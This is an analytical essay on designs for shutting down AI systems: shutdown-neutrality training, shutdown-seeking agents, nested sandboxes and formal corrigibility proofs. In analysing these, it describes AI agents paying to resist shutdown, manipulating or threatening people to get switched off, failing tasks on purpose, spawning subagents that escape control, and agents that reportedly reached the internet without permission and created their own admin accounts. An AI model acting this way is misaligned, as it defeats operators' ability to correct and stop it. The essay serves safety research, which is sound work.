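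An agent that can't remember its earlier runs can't alternate between short and long ones, so its best policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability. It also has to perform well at both lengths, because a poor run of either length loses points.

The simplest test environments are gridworlds, which are small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board has walls, coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown when the agent steps on it. Two numbers measure how the agent does:

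Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins the agent expects at that length ÷ most coins any policy could expect at that length)

When a run can be short or long, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores 1 for neutrality, one that chooses the long run 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. If an agent chooses each length half the time and collects the only available coin in short runs but two of the three coins in long runs, its usefulness score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

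In the 2024 experiments, simple agents trained with DReST learned to be both useful and neutral. Thornley and colleagues called this "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues then applied DReST to agents that use deep neural networks and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

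With two standard training algorithms, the network-based agents scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward. The usefulness measure compares an agent only with the best possible result for the length of its run, so a higher score doesn't mean that the agent collected more coins. An agent that always pressed the button and then missed a few coins would score below the maximum even if its total was the highest.

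The language models also reached nearly the maximum usefulness. Cullen and colleagues then put them in a situation unlike their training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. This is the behaviour that the third theorem predicts for patient agents with complete preferences, and that neutral agents should avoid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
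|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the most likely choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The second row looks much better than the first, but which one matters depends on how people run the model. If the software always takes the most likely answer, the trained Qwen almost never pays. But deployed models usually pick answers at random according to their probabilities, and Qwen would then still pay about three times in ten. Training a model to vary its choices might contribute to this, if the model also starts to vary a choice it should make the same way every time. A measured failure rate of 30 per cent is very high for a shutdown mechanism, although these are small models and early experiments.

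### The price of neutrality, and whether it lasts

Thorstad's main complaint is that the usefulness score overstates how useful neutral agents are. In one of his gridworlds, a run lasts two moves, and pressing the button adds three more. An agent needs the extra moves to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both, and a neutral agent does so only about half the time, but both agents receive a perfect usefulness score.

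If the short run has one coin and the long run has 1,000, the ordinary agent gets 1,000 and the neutral agent averages 500.5. There is no upper limit on the number of coins the neutral agent can give up this way. With two equally likely lengths, it still gets at least half of what it could have had, but with ten it might get only a tenth.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying tax, which is that whether or not you end up in jail, you are better off having kept the money. The argument leaves out that keeping the money makes jail more likely, and the neutral agent similarly leaves out that pressing the button would give it more time.

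Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. A defender can add that the design ignores the benefit of extra time on purpose, since an agent that counted it would also count the benefit of blocking a stop. How much usefulness is lost depends on who controls the length of a run. If the operators can see that a longer run would be worthwhile, they can allow one, and the agent will work well in it. The loss is greater when the agent has to keep itself running. If a warehouse robot's run counts as over when its battery goes flat, a neutral robot has no reason to spend two minutes charging. Its designers would have to count only an operator's stop as the end of a run, or charge the battery themselves.

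Thorstad thinks this drawback may not be worth accepting until there is better evidence that AI systems will resist shutdown in emergencies. That seems right for a system whose operators can simply unplug it, but less convincing for one that could interfere with its own switch, because the operators might not get that evidence until they already need the switch.

It's also unclear whether neutrality learned in training will carry over to new situations. A 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses, gives a reason for pessimism. It concerns an agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and others lead to states that it can revisit indefinitely. If shutting down is best under some reward function, then swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the other states produces a function under which an agent that cares enough about the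 future will avoid shutdown. Neither state came up in training, so both functions fit the training equally well. If there are many states to swap with and every function that fits the training is equally likely, few of the resulting agents will shut down.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are all equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an unattended albino snake just because they have never seen one. Today's models also learn general concepts that they apply to new cases. The language-model results fall between these positions. Training on one kind of choice clearly constrained the models' behaviour in another, but it only halved their average probability of paying.

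An agent might also lose its gaps because they can leave it worse off. The student has no preference between Vienna with the grant and Leeds, so she might swap the first for the second. She also has no preference between Leeds and Vienna without the grant, so she might swap again and end up £100 worse off. An agent that lost rewards this way in training might learn to rank everything. The usual answer is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. As long as the agent remembers its earlier choices, this rule blocks the second swap and leaves the gaps in place.

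A company might also undo an agent's neutrality by training it further with an ordinary reward, such as one based on how much the agent sells, because the agent will again get more reward from longer runs. DReST trains for the task as well as for neutrality, so a company could use it throughout instead. It is also easy to apply, because the trainers have to record how long each run lasted but don't have to recognise every way of tampering with a button.

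### Shutdown as the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If such an AI could reach its off button, it would press it and do nothing else. They would therefore put it in an "unfriendly environment", which keeps shutdown out of reach until the AI develops a dangerous capability. The operators can also offer shutdown in exchange for useful work.

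If the designers are worried about hacking, they can lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens only when someone cracks a cryptographic code. An AI that wants to be shut down will open the safe if it learns to hack. Until then, it has to do what people ask in order to be shut down. If the designers are worried about internet access, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. They can also command the AI not to shut down, so that it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

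Most shutdown mechanisms depend on a person noticing the danger and giving the order. In this design, the AI's new ability triggers the shutdown, even if nobody has noticed the ability. But the designers have to predict which abilities are dangerous and make sure each one lets the AI reach the shutdown button.

Goldstein and Robinson also think that shutdown is easier to specify than most goals. Shutdown could mean, for example, that the AI's use of computing power falls below a threshold, and trainers could reward the AI whenever it presses a button that switches it off. An AI that has to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be completely sure it has succeeded, so it may go on counting them and making spares, using more and more resources. Once an AI has shut down, it can't keep acting to make sure it has met its goal.

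If an AI with shutdown as its goal thinks it will get only one attempt, it might still try to disable anyone who could interfere first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would be a poor plan, because people might then block the shutdown, whereas simply trying to shut down would probably work. They add that people who notice such a plan can always let the AI shut down.

Training might also produce a slightly different goal. An AI that learned to value pressing the button rather than being off would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. An AI that learned to value the number of shutdowns would want someone to keep switching it back on. And if the AI regards all its copies as itself, it might try to destroy every machine that could be running one.

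Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft online before publication, and several readers raised problems about restarts. If an AI wants to be off permanently, the people who could turn it back on are an obstacle. One reader suggested that it might start a nuclear war so that nobody was left to restart, repair or power it. Goldstein and Robinson had expected more danger from AIs that want a temporary shutdown, since these might set up defences to protect themselves while off. Either goal seems to give the AI a reason to control what happens after it stops, unless it cares only about stopping once and not about what follows.

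### Misbehaving in order to be stopped

Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent whose goal is to be shut down may alarm people into pressing its shutdown button. The draft argued that such manipulation would do no significant harm, since the AI would only get itself switched off. One reader objected that arranging to kill thousands of people would certainly get an AI shut down. Another noted that failing catastrophically at difficult tasks, such as automating research, is much easier than succeeding, so an AI with this goal would choose to fail.

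The second reader also compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. One demands money for a staples factory, and the other demands to be shut down. People who receive either threat will try to switch the AI off. This gives the first AI a reason not to make threats, because it can't make staples if it's off. Shutdown is the second AI's goal, so the prospect of being switched off doesn't deter it.

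Someone else in the discussion suggested that people should commit to giving in immediately to any plausible threat from such an AI. They would lose its work but have a strong reason to build the next one better. This might deal with threats, but not with an AI that causes harm without threatening it first because it expects that to work faster.

The published paper treats manipulation as a fault in the environment that designers can correct. If an AI that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, the designers can restart it in an environment where misbehaving brings less reward than working. One option is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power to almost nothing without switching it off. The AI then gets no quick reward for misbehaving and has too little computing power to cause more trouble.

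A slow shutdown assumes that people can cut the AI's computing power from outside while it is misbehaving, so it works only if they already have a reliable switch. Starting again also assumes that people can learn from the first failure without serious harm, which is true of disturbing pictures but would not be true of an attack on a power grid.

A shutdown-seeking AI that has to deliver paperclips before it can stop might build helpers, or subagents, that don't have shutdown as a goal. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the AI would risk losing control of its helpers, just as people risk losing control of AI, and so might give them a shutdown goal too. But an AI that is about to switch off permanently has little reason to control what its helpers do afterwards. One reader of the draft described an AI that builds a research assistant it can control and hands it over in exchange for shutdown,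 after which the assistant escapes human control.

Another reader asked what the AI would have to switch off. A language-model agent may consist of many copies running at once, and it may train modified versions of itself. If it counts only one running copy as itself, it can reach its goal by shutting down that copy while the others keep running. Versions that don't have shutdown as a goal will also tend to outlast those that do.

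### Two sandboxes

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down, and which pursues a secondary goal of helping people if it can't achieve the first. The design is meant to give the AI a route to shutdown that is quicker and less harmful than any other. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes and communicates with people through a narrow channel such as text messages.

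The builders make the outer sandbox as hard and slow to escape as they can. They make the inner one weaker, so that any AI capable enough to worry them can escape it. Between the two they put a very simple, fast and reliable off button. An AI that escapes the inner sandbox therefore finds the button before it can reach anything else, and presses it because shutdown is its primary goal.

The designers attach an exit to each dangerous ability so that the inner sandbox opens at the right point. They might set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit will shut it down. The run ends whether the AI reaches the website itself or persuades a person to go there. They could also catch an AI that is becoming good at manipulation by letting it out for solving puzzles about what other people believe and want, if the puzzles are easier than manipulating its operators. Under this design,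 the OpenAI agent that reached the internet without permission in May 2026 would have ended its run by visiting the website, if its training had really given it the goal of shutting down.

If the inner sandbox is too weak, the operators lose a useful AI but are otherwise safe. If it is too strong, or if the designers overlooked a dangerous ability, the AI keeps running with that ability and still has shutdown as its goal. The design then fails dangerously, because the AI will look for another way to shut down.

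Conitzer's extreme example of a bad way for the AI to get itself shut down is blowing up the world. The designers can tell the AI to leave the inner sandbox and press the button, and that breaking out of the outer sandbox is definitely not the preferred way. They can also define its goal as pressing the button and thereby shutting down, which rules out pressing a disconnected button or stopping some other way. These instructions help only if the AI has learned to follow them as intended.

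Another danger is that an AI that could shut down today might instead spend a month arranging the world so that its plan can't fail, or preparing a backup. The simple button is supposed to make such preparation pointless. But Conitzer notes that a language model's instructions compete with its earlier training. If it was trained to complete every objective it receives, it may put off shutting down until it has done the secondary task as well as possible, even if that means making major changes in the world.

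An AI might also help other AIs shut down before it presses its own button. Suppose many similar AIs in the same position reason in the same way. One of them might conclude that if it helps the others to shut down, they are probably helping it too, so its own chance of shutdown is higher, even if its help doesn't cause theirs. Helping makes sense under some theories of rational choice, such as evidential decision theory, in which an agent should do whatever would be the best news about its prospects, but not under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. Conitzer suggests defining the goal as shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough to prevent this.

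### When the operators raise the wall

Conitzer's design also depends on what people do after the AI has switched itself off. They have lost a valuable system, and can get it back by making the inner sandbox a little stronger. That may be reasonable if they have studied what happened and found that the ability the AI used to reach its button was harmless. If they strengthen the sandbox and restart the AI without doing so, they have removed the safeguard. Competing companies might do this repeatedly, until the AI is capable enough to be dangerous but still can't reach its button.

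Operators might restart the AI after a short pause, as OpenAI did when it resumed testing days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A self-shutdown would be a clearer warning than most, but operators could still ignore it.

An AI could also stay inside the inner sandbox for years, while people came to depend on it, and then find a way out. The switch would then work as designed but might still cause a disaster. Going back to an older, less capable model might not help, because the AI may have escaped using something new in the world, such as a widely reported discovery, that the older model could use too. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

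Such puzzles would also limit the time an AI wastes trying to escape. Conitzer expects designers can make it worthwhile for the AI to give up after a short attempt and get on with its job, at least for a good while. Even then, a company might leave out the shutdown goal to avoid losing that small amount of time.

Conitzer sets out the conditions for success in an informal theorem. It describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each kind of ability. For every dangerous combination of scores, there has to be a combination that is lower on every score and meets four conditions:

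1. It is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI whose scores lie between the two combinations, and finish testing it before they try anything more capable.
3. That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
4. The developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

Under these conditions, nobody builds a dangerous AI, because a weaker one shuts itself down first and its developers then stop building stronger ones.

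Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at 100 on a scale of persuasion and can leave the inner sandbox at 80. If developers go from an AI that scores 70 to one that scores 90, the new AI shuts itself down, which warns them. If they go straight from 70 to 110, the first AI that could trigger the warning is already dangerous. The exit from the inner sandbox also has to suit the AI's other abilities. If the AI is very persuasive but can barely program, it needs an exit it can reach by persuasion, because it can't use one that requires hacking.

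Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doesn't claim that they hold. The fourth concerns how every developer behaves, which no feature of the AI can guarantee. Conitzer also considers a more modest claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never makes things less safe. The goal might well catch a dangerous AI that the other measures missed. But it also gives the AI a reason it wouldn't otherwise have to frighten people into switching it off, whenever the inner sandbox is too strong for it and the alternative is a long and difficult job.

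## What can be proved about a shutdown design

Conitzer's informal theorem depends on how every developer behaves, which nobody can prove. Nayebi tries to make the guarantee depend more on the agent's objectives, and proves results about agents that make mistakes, work for many rounds and start copies of themselves. How far these proofs apply to a real system depends on how closely the system resembles the model used in the proofs.

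### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi's model is the off-switch game with private information on both sides, plus messages from the agent. The agent scores each outcome on five objectives, in order of importance:

1. *Deference* is +1 if the agent proposes its plan and waits, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access* is a penalty of up to 1 for changing the chance that the off switch works.
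3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact* is a penalty of up to 1 for making a range of other goals easier or harder to achieve than if the agent had done nothing.
5. *The task* is worth anything from −B to B.

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. The weights, w₁ to w₅, get smaller down the list and have to meet three conditions, where c is the smallest penalty above zero that the low-impact objective can give:

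- w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅
- w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅
- w₄ > 2Bw₅ ÷ c

If B is 10 and c is 0.5, the weights 100, 80, 60, 50 and 1 meet these conditions. They give the following totals:

| What the agent does | Deference | Switch | Truth | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking, everything else perfect | −100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 10 | −30 |
| Asks, everything else as bad as possible | 100 | 0 | −60 | −50 | −10 | −20 |
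| Asks and lies, best task result | 100 | 0 | −60 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Asks honestly, worst task result | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 | −10 | 150 |

Asking scores higher than not asking even in the first two rows, where everything else favours not asking. Nayebi's proof generalises this. If an agent sometimes acts without asking, making it ask on those occasions would raise its total, by at least 10 each time in this example, so the original agent wasn't maximising its total. The same argument rules out lies and avoidable impact, so an agent that maximises the total always asks, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum, and only then tries to do well at its task.

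The theorem establishes only what the agent will choose. When the person answers "stop", the rules of the game put the agent into a permanent off state, so the model leaves out failures such as a cut cable or a frozen timer. The proof also depends on a rule that waiting leaves the switch intact. With the weights above, making the switch 10 percentage points less reliable would lower the agent's score under the second objective by only 8 points, while its task results can differ by 20, so a better task result could outweigh the loss.

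Rob, the assistant that booked hotels for Alice, stopped asking once it expected too many wrong answers. Nayebi's agent gets its 100 points for asking, however poor it thinks the person's judgement is. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore describes the design as meeting the corrigibility criteria without any uncertainty about what people want. The drawback is that the agent asks before every action, so someone has to approve each one, and the agent follows the answer even when it is bad.

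Asking a person for approval doesn't ensure a good result either. In one of Nayebi's examples, the plan is worth −2, stopping is worth −1 and the person approves everything. The agent meets every single-round requirement, yet the average result is −2. To prove that the average is no worse than neutral, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, two of Carey and Everitt's three conditions.

### When the agent has to learn its objectives

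A real agent would have to learn its five scores from examples, and it might not find the best plan. Nayebi allows for both kinds of error. Let m be the largest gap between the learned total and the true total in any possible situation, and let p be how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. In a single round, the chance that the agent fails to ask, lies or has avoidable impact is then at most

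(p + 4m) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The three Δs are the margins by which asking, honesty and low impact score higher than the alternatives in the least favourable case. In the example they are 10, 50 and 5, so the second bracket is 0.32. If both errors are 0.01 points, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 × 0.32, or 1.6 per cent. If both are 1 point, on a scale that runs from −300 to 170, the limit is 160 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

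Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. Developers can measure an average error on test cases but not the largest error across every situation an agent might meet, and an agent that searches for high scores will tend to find the situations where its learned score is too high.

Nayebi's claims for the design have become more modest. In the 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi calls the design implementable and suggests, for each score, a signal that could supply it in today's language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness. In the 2026 revision, Nayebi writes that the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

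### Many rounds and many agents

Over many rounds, an agent might accept losing points on deference now to score higher later. Nayebi's theorem for many rounds rules this out by requiring each margin to be larger than anything the agent could gain afterwards. This possible gain depends on the discount factor γ, the value in the current round of one point in the next.

Nayebi's appendix puts the highest workable γ at 1/3, but the order of the weights lowers the limit further. Later rounds can change the total by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (counting the task as Bw₅). The low-impact margin has to exceed that change, but it is less than w₄, which is less than a quarter of the sum, so γ must be below 1/9. A point three rounds away then counts for less than 1/700 of a point today. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover patient agents, which Thornley's third theorem shows will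 make sacrifices to avoid a shutdown. For these agents, Nayebi proposes capping the size of the rewards, but the paper doesn't show how to do this without also shrinking the margins.

If the agent makes no errors, its chance of failure stays at zero for any number of rounds. Otherwise, the upper limit on that chance is multiplied by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term for each round. At γ = 1/3, ten rounds multiply it by 29,524, and a smaller γ multiplies it by more. The low γ required for the margins therefore weakens the guarantee over long runs, which require a high γ.

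Two other parts of the theorem give very little protection. Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures above, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For the halfway mark and 100 rounds, this upper limit is 99.9 per cent. The result about benefit applies only if the task is worth on average at least B, the most that any round can be worth, in every round without a failure. Even then, the formula allows no error.

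In the model, the agent is assumed to start subagents through one action, "spawn", which gives each of them the same five objectives. This assumption does not cover an agent that delegates work to another company's AI model or schedules a script to run every night without using "spawn".

Nayebi also proves that no agent maximising a single reward can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment where one action overwrites all the agent's later rewards with a larger number. Nayebi's five weighted scores also add up to one number, so an agent that could overwrite this total would have the same reason to do it. The positive theorems leave this action out. The 2026 version adds a penalty for changing the objectives, but it wouldn't deter the agent if the gain from overwriting the total were large enough.

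### Why no program can check every program

An attacker might also rewrite the agent's objectives. The operators would then want a program that could determine from the altered code whether the agent would ever disobey a stop order. Nayebi proves that no program can do this correctly for every agent.

The proof uses the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. The argument goes roughly as follows:

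1. Suppose a checker could read any agent's code and always tell correctly whether the agent would ever disobey a stop order.
2. Take any program P, and write an agent that runs P in the background. The agent obeys stop orders while P is running and ignores them once P has finished.
3. This agent will disobey some possible order if P eventually finishes, and none if P runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the agent would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Since this would work for every P, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

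*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains Turing's result with a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the entry says, so the catalogue can't be right about every book. In the same way, an AI that could run a checker on its own code could do the opposite of what the checker predicted. The paper also uses Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

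A useful checker might still be right about many agents and answer "don't know" about the rest. Nayebi lists three ways to deal with the limit: restrict the kinds of agent people build, accept statistical evidence, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept the restriction and pursues the other two.

Checking becomes possible if the checker has to cover only the agent's first H steps. The checker can then run the agent many times in a simulator and count the failures. Nayebi's version adds random noise to the results so that the developer doesn't have to reveal private data. It passes the agent if the estimated failure rate is below 1/4.

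If neither the agent nor the simulator involves chance, every run goes the same way, so the true rate is 0 or 1 and the test can determine which. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose failure probability is exactly zero, but with enough runs, an agent that disobeys in one run out of ten would almost always pass the test. So would an agent that waits until step H + 1 to disobey.

### Choosing a design that always halts

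Builders can choose which programs to build, so they don't need a checker that works for every program. Melo and colleagues recommend making AI systems from parts with proven properties and requiring that the whole system always halts.

A single pass through a language model's network is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always ends. To write text, the software repeats this pass until the model produces an end marker. The marker might never come, so the software also sets a maximum length. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, that an agent program puts another loop around the model, so the run is again not guaranteed to end. One of their solutions is a counter for the whole run.

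Suppose software limits an agent to 500 calls to its model and cuts off each reply at 1,000 words. A counter starts at 500, drops by one at each call, and ends the program at zero. If every tool the agent uses also has a time limit, the program must halt after at most 500,000 words, whatever the model writes, and the proof is short because it doesn't require understanding the model.

An agent that always halts by its 500th call may still ignore a stop order at its third. It may also start subagents. If every program can start two more with fresh counters, each one halts, but the number of programs can keep growing forever. The designers could make subagents share their parent's remaining calls, so that all of them together never make more than 500. This works only for subagents whose calls are counted, which may not include a script on somebody else's server. Halting a program also doesn't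 cancel payments it has already made.

Melo and colleagues also suggest penalising a system for running past its time limit, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. This is weaker than a counter, which works whatever the system's aims are, because a penalty works only if the system has learned to avoid it.

They accept that a system that always halts may still be misaligned. Its behaviour can be checked in principle because it halts, but checking every case could take far too long. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a manageable number of steps, whereas a system with a megabit of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take about 38 million years on a computer doing a billion a second.

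Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite, halting systems doesn't solve the problem. One such system may be checkable, but no general procedure can check them all, and a system that rewrites itself could become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no program can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can stay certified as safe.

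That conclusion holds for a checker that has to handle every possible change. A designer could instead reject any change that doesn't come with a proof of safety, or keep the part that handles stop orders out of the system's reach. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices, such as a loss of generality. That loss seems acceptable for a shutdown mechanism, which only has to stop the system.

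### A small module that people can verify

Melo and colleagues describe a filter that inspects each of a system's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The rule for what to reject is hard to write because it has to capture what people value. A rule for stop orders is much easier to write, since the filter can reject every output once the order arrives.

Carey's shutdown module could work this way. A minimal version would sit between the agent and everything it controls, and would have only two states:

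| State now | Stop signal? | Next state | Lets the agent's command through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | No | Running | Yes |
| Running | Yes | Stopped | No |
| Stopped | No | Stopped | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Stopped | No |

Anyone can check all four rows by hand. No row leads from "stopped" back to "running", and the module blocks every command while stopped, so it will never pass on another command after it reads a stop signal. This is true for every possible agent, and it doesn't contradict the halting result, because the proof doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

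The proof covers only the table, so engineers still have to show that the module's program matches the table and that the processor runs the program correctly. For example, if a power cut resets the module to "running", the real device has a transition that isn't in the table. The proof also starts when the module reads the signal, so it doesn't cover a broken button or an operator who never presses it.

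Another gap is that commands can bypass the module. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts and groups of programs. A filter on the agents' commands would not have stopped programs already running elsewhere.

Carey requires that the agent have a reason to keep the module and no reason to damage it. Verifying the module's code can't establish this either, because the agent's reasons depend on the rest of the system, which is too complicated to verify.

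Carey tries adjusting the rewards of the robot with a sign error, but this has the same problems as other designs that compensate an agent for being stopped. Even with a balancing reward, the robot avoids the button if it gains slightly by doing so, for example by reusing the button's hardware. If the module runs on separate hardware that the agent can't reach, the agent's incentives matter less, and safety depends on how good the separation is.

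### An algorithm that needs the missing answer

Carey and Everitt take a more direct approach, called constrained optimisation. Their algorithm discards every policy that fails obedience, vigilance or caution, then chooses whichever of the rest does best at the task. If at least one policy qualifies, the chosen policy meets all three conditions by construction, so almost no proof is needed.

Of the four policies in the chatbot example, the algorithm picks the one that leaves the user alone and obeys, even though the chatbot's task is to keep people talking.

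The tests for vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, because they compare how good different outcomes are for that person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who knew this function could simply build an AI to maximise it, and that people want AI to be correctable partly in case its utility function is wrong.

Obedience doesn't depend on what people value, only on a definition of shutdown, which is already hard to write for a system that has handed work to other agents. But if the designers could test only for obedience, two of the chatbot's four policies would remain. Both keep half of the users talking, so the algorithm couldn't choose between them based on the task. One of them is the manipulative policy, which has the worst average of the four.

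Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes that don't need a full account of what people value. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, which would help the person stay vigilant. Penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution.

Nayebi's truthfulness and low-impact objectives are substitutes of the same kind, with the advantage that designers can define them without knowing the person's utility function. But an agent that sends no message gets the maximum score for truthfulness. The person may therefore approve a harmful plan because nobody told them a fact that would have made them stop it. For this reason, Nayebi still has to assume a vigilant person to prove results about benefit.

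## The person who has to give the order

Carey's shutdown module blocks every command once it reads a stop signal, but somebody has to send it. That person has to find out that something is wrong, judge that stopping is better than carrying on, resist any attempt to talk them out of it, have the authority to act, and act early enough. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the alert and had traced it to the right test, but they misjudged it and advised against a stop.

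### Trusting the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people in fields such as aviation to overlook problems that the system fails to flag and to follow the system's advice when it is wrong. Overlooked problems are especially serious for shutdown, because an operator who waits for an alarm has no reason to shut the system down if the alarm never sounds.

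Wrong advice is easier to study. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines the bias in pathology, describes a way to isolate it. The researcher records a person's own judgement, shows them the machine's output, and counts how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. Without the first answer, the researcher can't tell whether the machine's output caused the mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

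*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance allows needless stops, so rejecting good advice is the safer error for someone with a stop button. However, it could make a useful system very slow. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook a problem that the machine hasn't flagged.

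The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to fix the AI's mistakes if a fix took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. This suggests that people will be less likely to use a stop procedure that requires a long form and two signatures than one that requires pressing a single button, even if both work.

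These experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias, and three that found only weak evidence, gave experts a task like their normal work. That is encouraging for a control room staffed by trained engineers, but a dangerous AI failure may not resemble their normal work.

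Expertise isn't complete protection either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards old habits. Testing human review only in its first month may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people will behave a year later.

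### When the agent decides whether to ask

People can't check every decision, so a designer might have the agent bring them only the risky ones. *The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford, examines when this is safe. At each step, an existing AI proposes an action. The agent then chooses to *play*, which carries out the action, or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the system down. In every other case, the action goes ahead.

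The person therefore can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati chose this rule deliberately, to study what would make an agent ask when nobody can force it to. Their main theorem is that if an agent gains by playing where it would otherwise have asked, the person is no worse off. It has two assumptions:

- The game has a shared score, called a potential. Whenever either side changes its own policy, its gain or loss equals the change in this score.
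- Apart from that score, the person doesn't lose anything by being asked less often.

The proof is that if the agent gains by playing, the shared score rises by the same amount. The person then gains that amount plus whatever they save by not being asked.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. The theorem is then true almost by definition, and the hard part is choosing the reward. In one simulation, Overman and Bayati deduct 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the agent asks and 0.1 when the person oversees. Over a single step, a check loses 0.2 points, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.4 per cent (0.2/50). If the person catches only half of the unsafe actions, the threshold doubles to 0.8 per cent. An agent that learns this will ask an inattentive person less often.

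With such a reward, Overman and Bayati prove that if any pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, one such pair does so with the least possible oversight. But someone has to specify which actions are unsafe, and the agent has to share the person's reward. If each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to κ per step, the person may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking. The simulation uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a difference of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40 points, nearly as bad as an unsafe action.

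The simulated agent had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava on its usual route. During training, the share of unsafe runs fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the agent and its overseer settled on intervening in 28.2 per cent of steps. Overman and Bayati also tested the design on 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. A language model played the human overseer in those tests, so the results show that two programs can learn to coordinate, but don't show whether a person would stay alert after weeks of routine requests.

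### Changing one's mind

A person who is paying attention may still not be in control. Carey and Everitt use a test called *non-obstruction*, which Turner proposed. An agent is non-obstructive if, after any change in the person's values and the resulting change in their behaviour, the average result is at least as good as if the agent had shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes this test exactly when it is obedient and ensures that the person is vigilant. The theorem applies only to changes that don't make a vigilant person less vigilant, so it doesn't cover a user who grows fond of a chatbot and stops noticing what it does.

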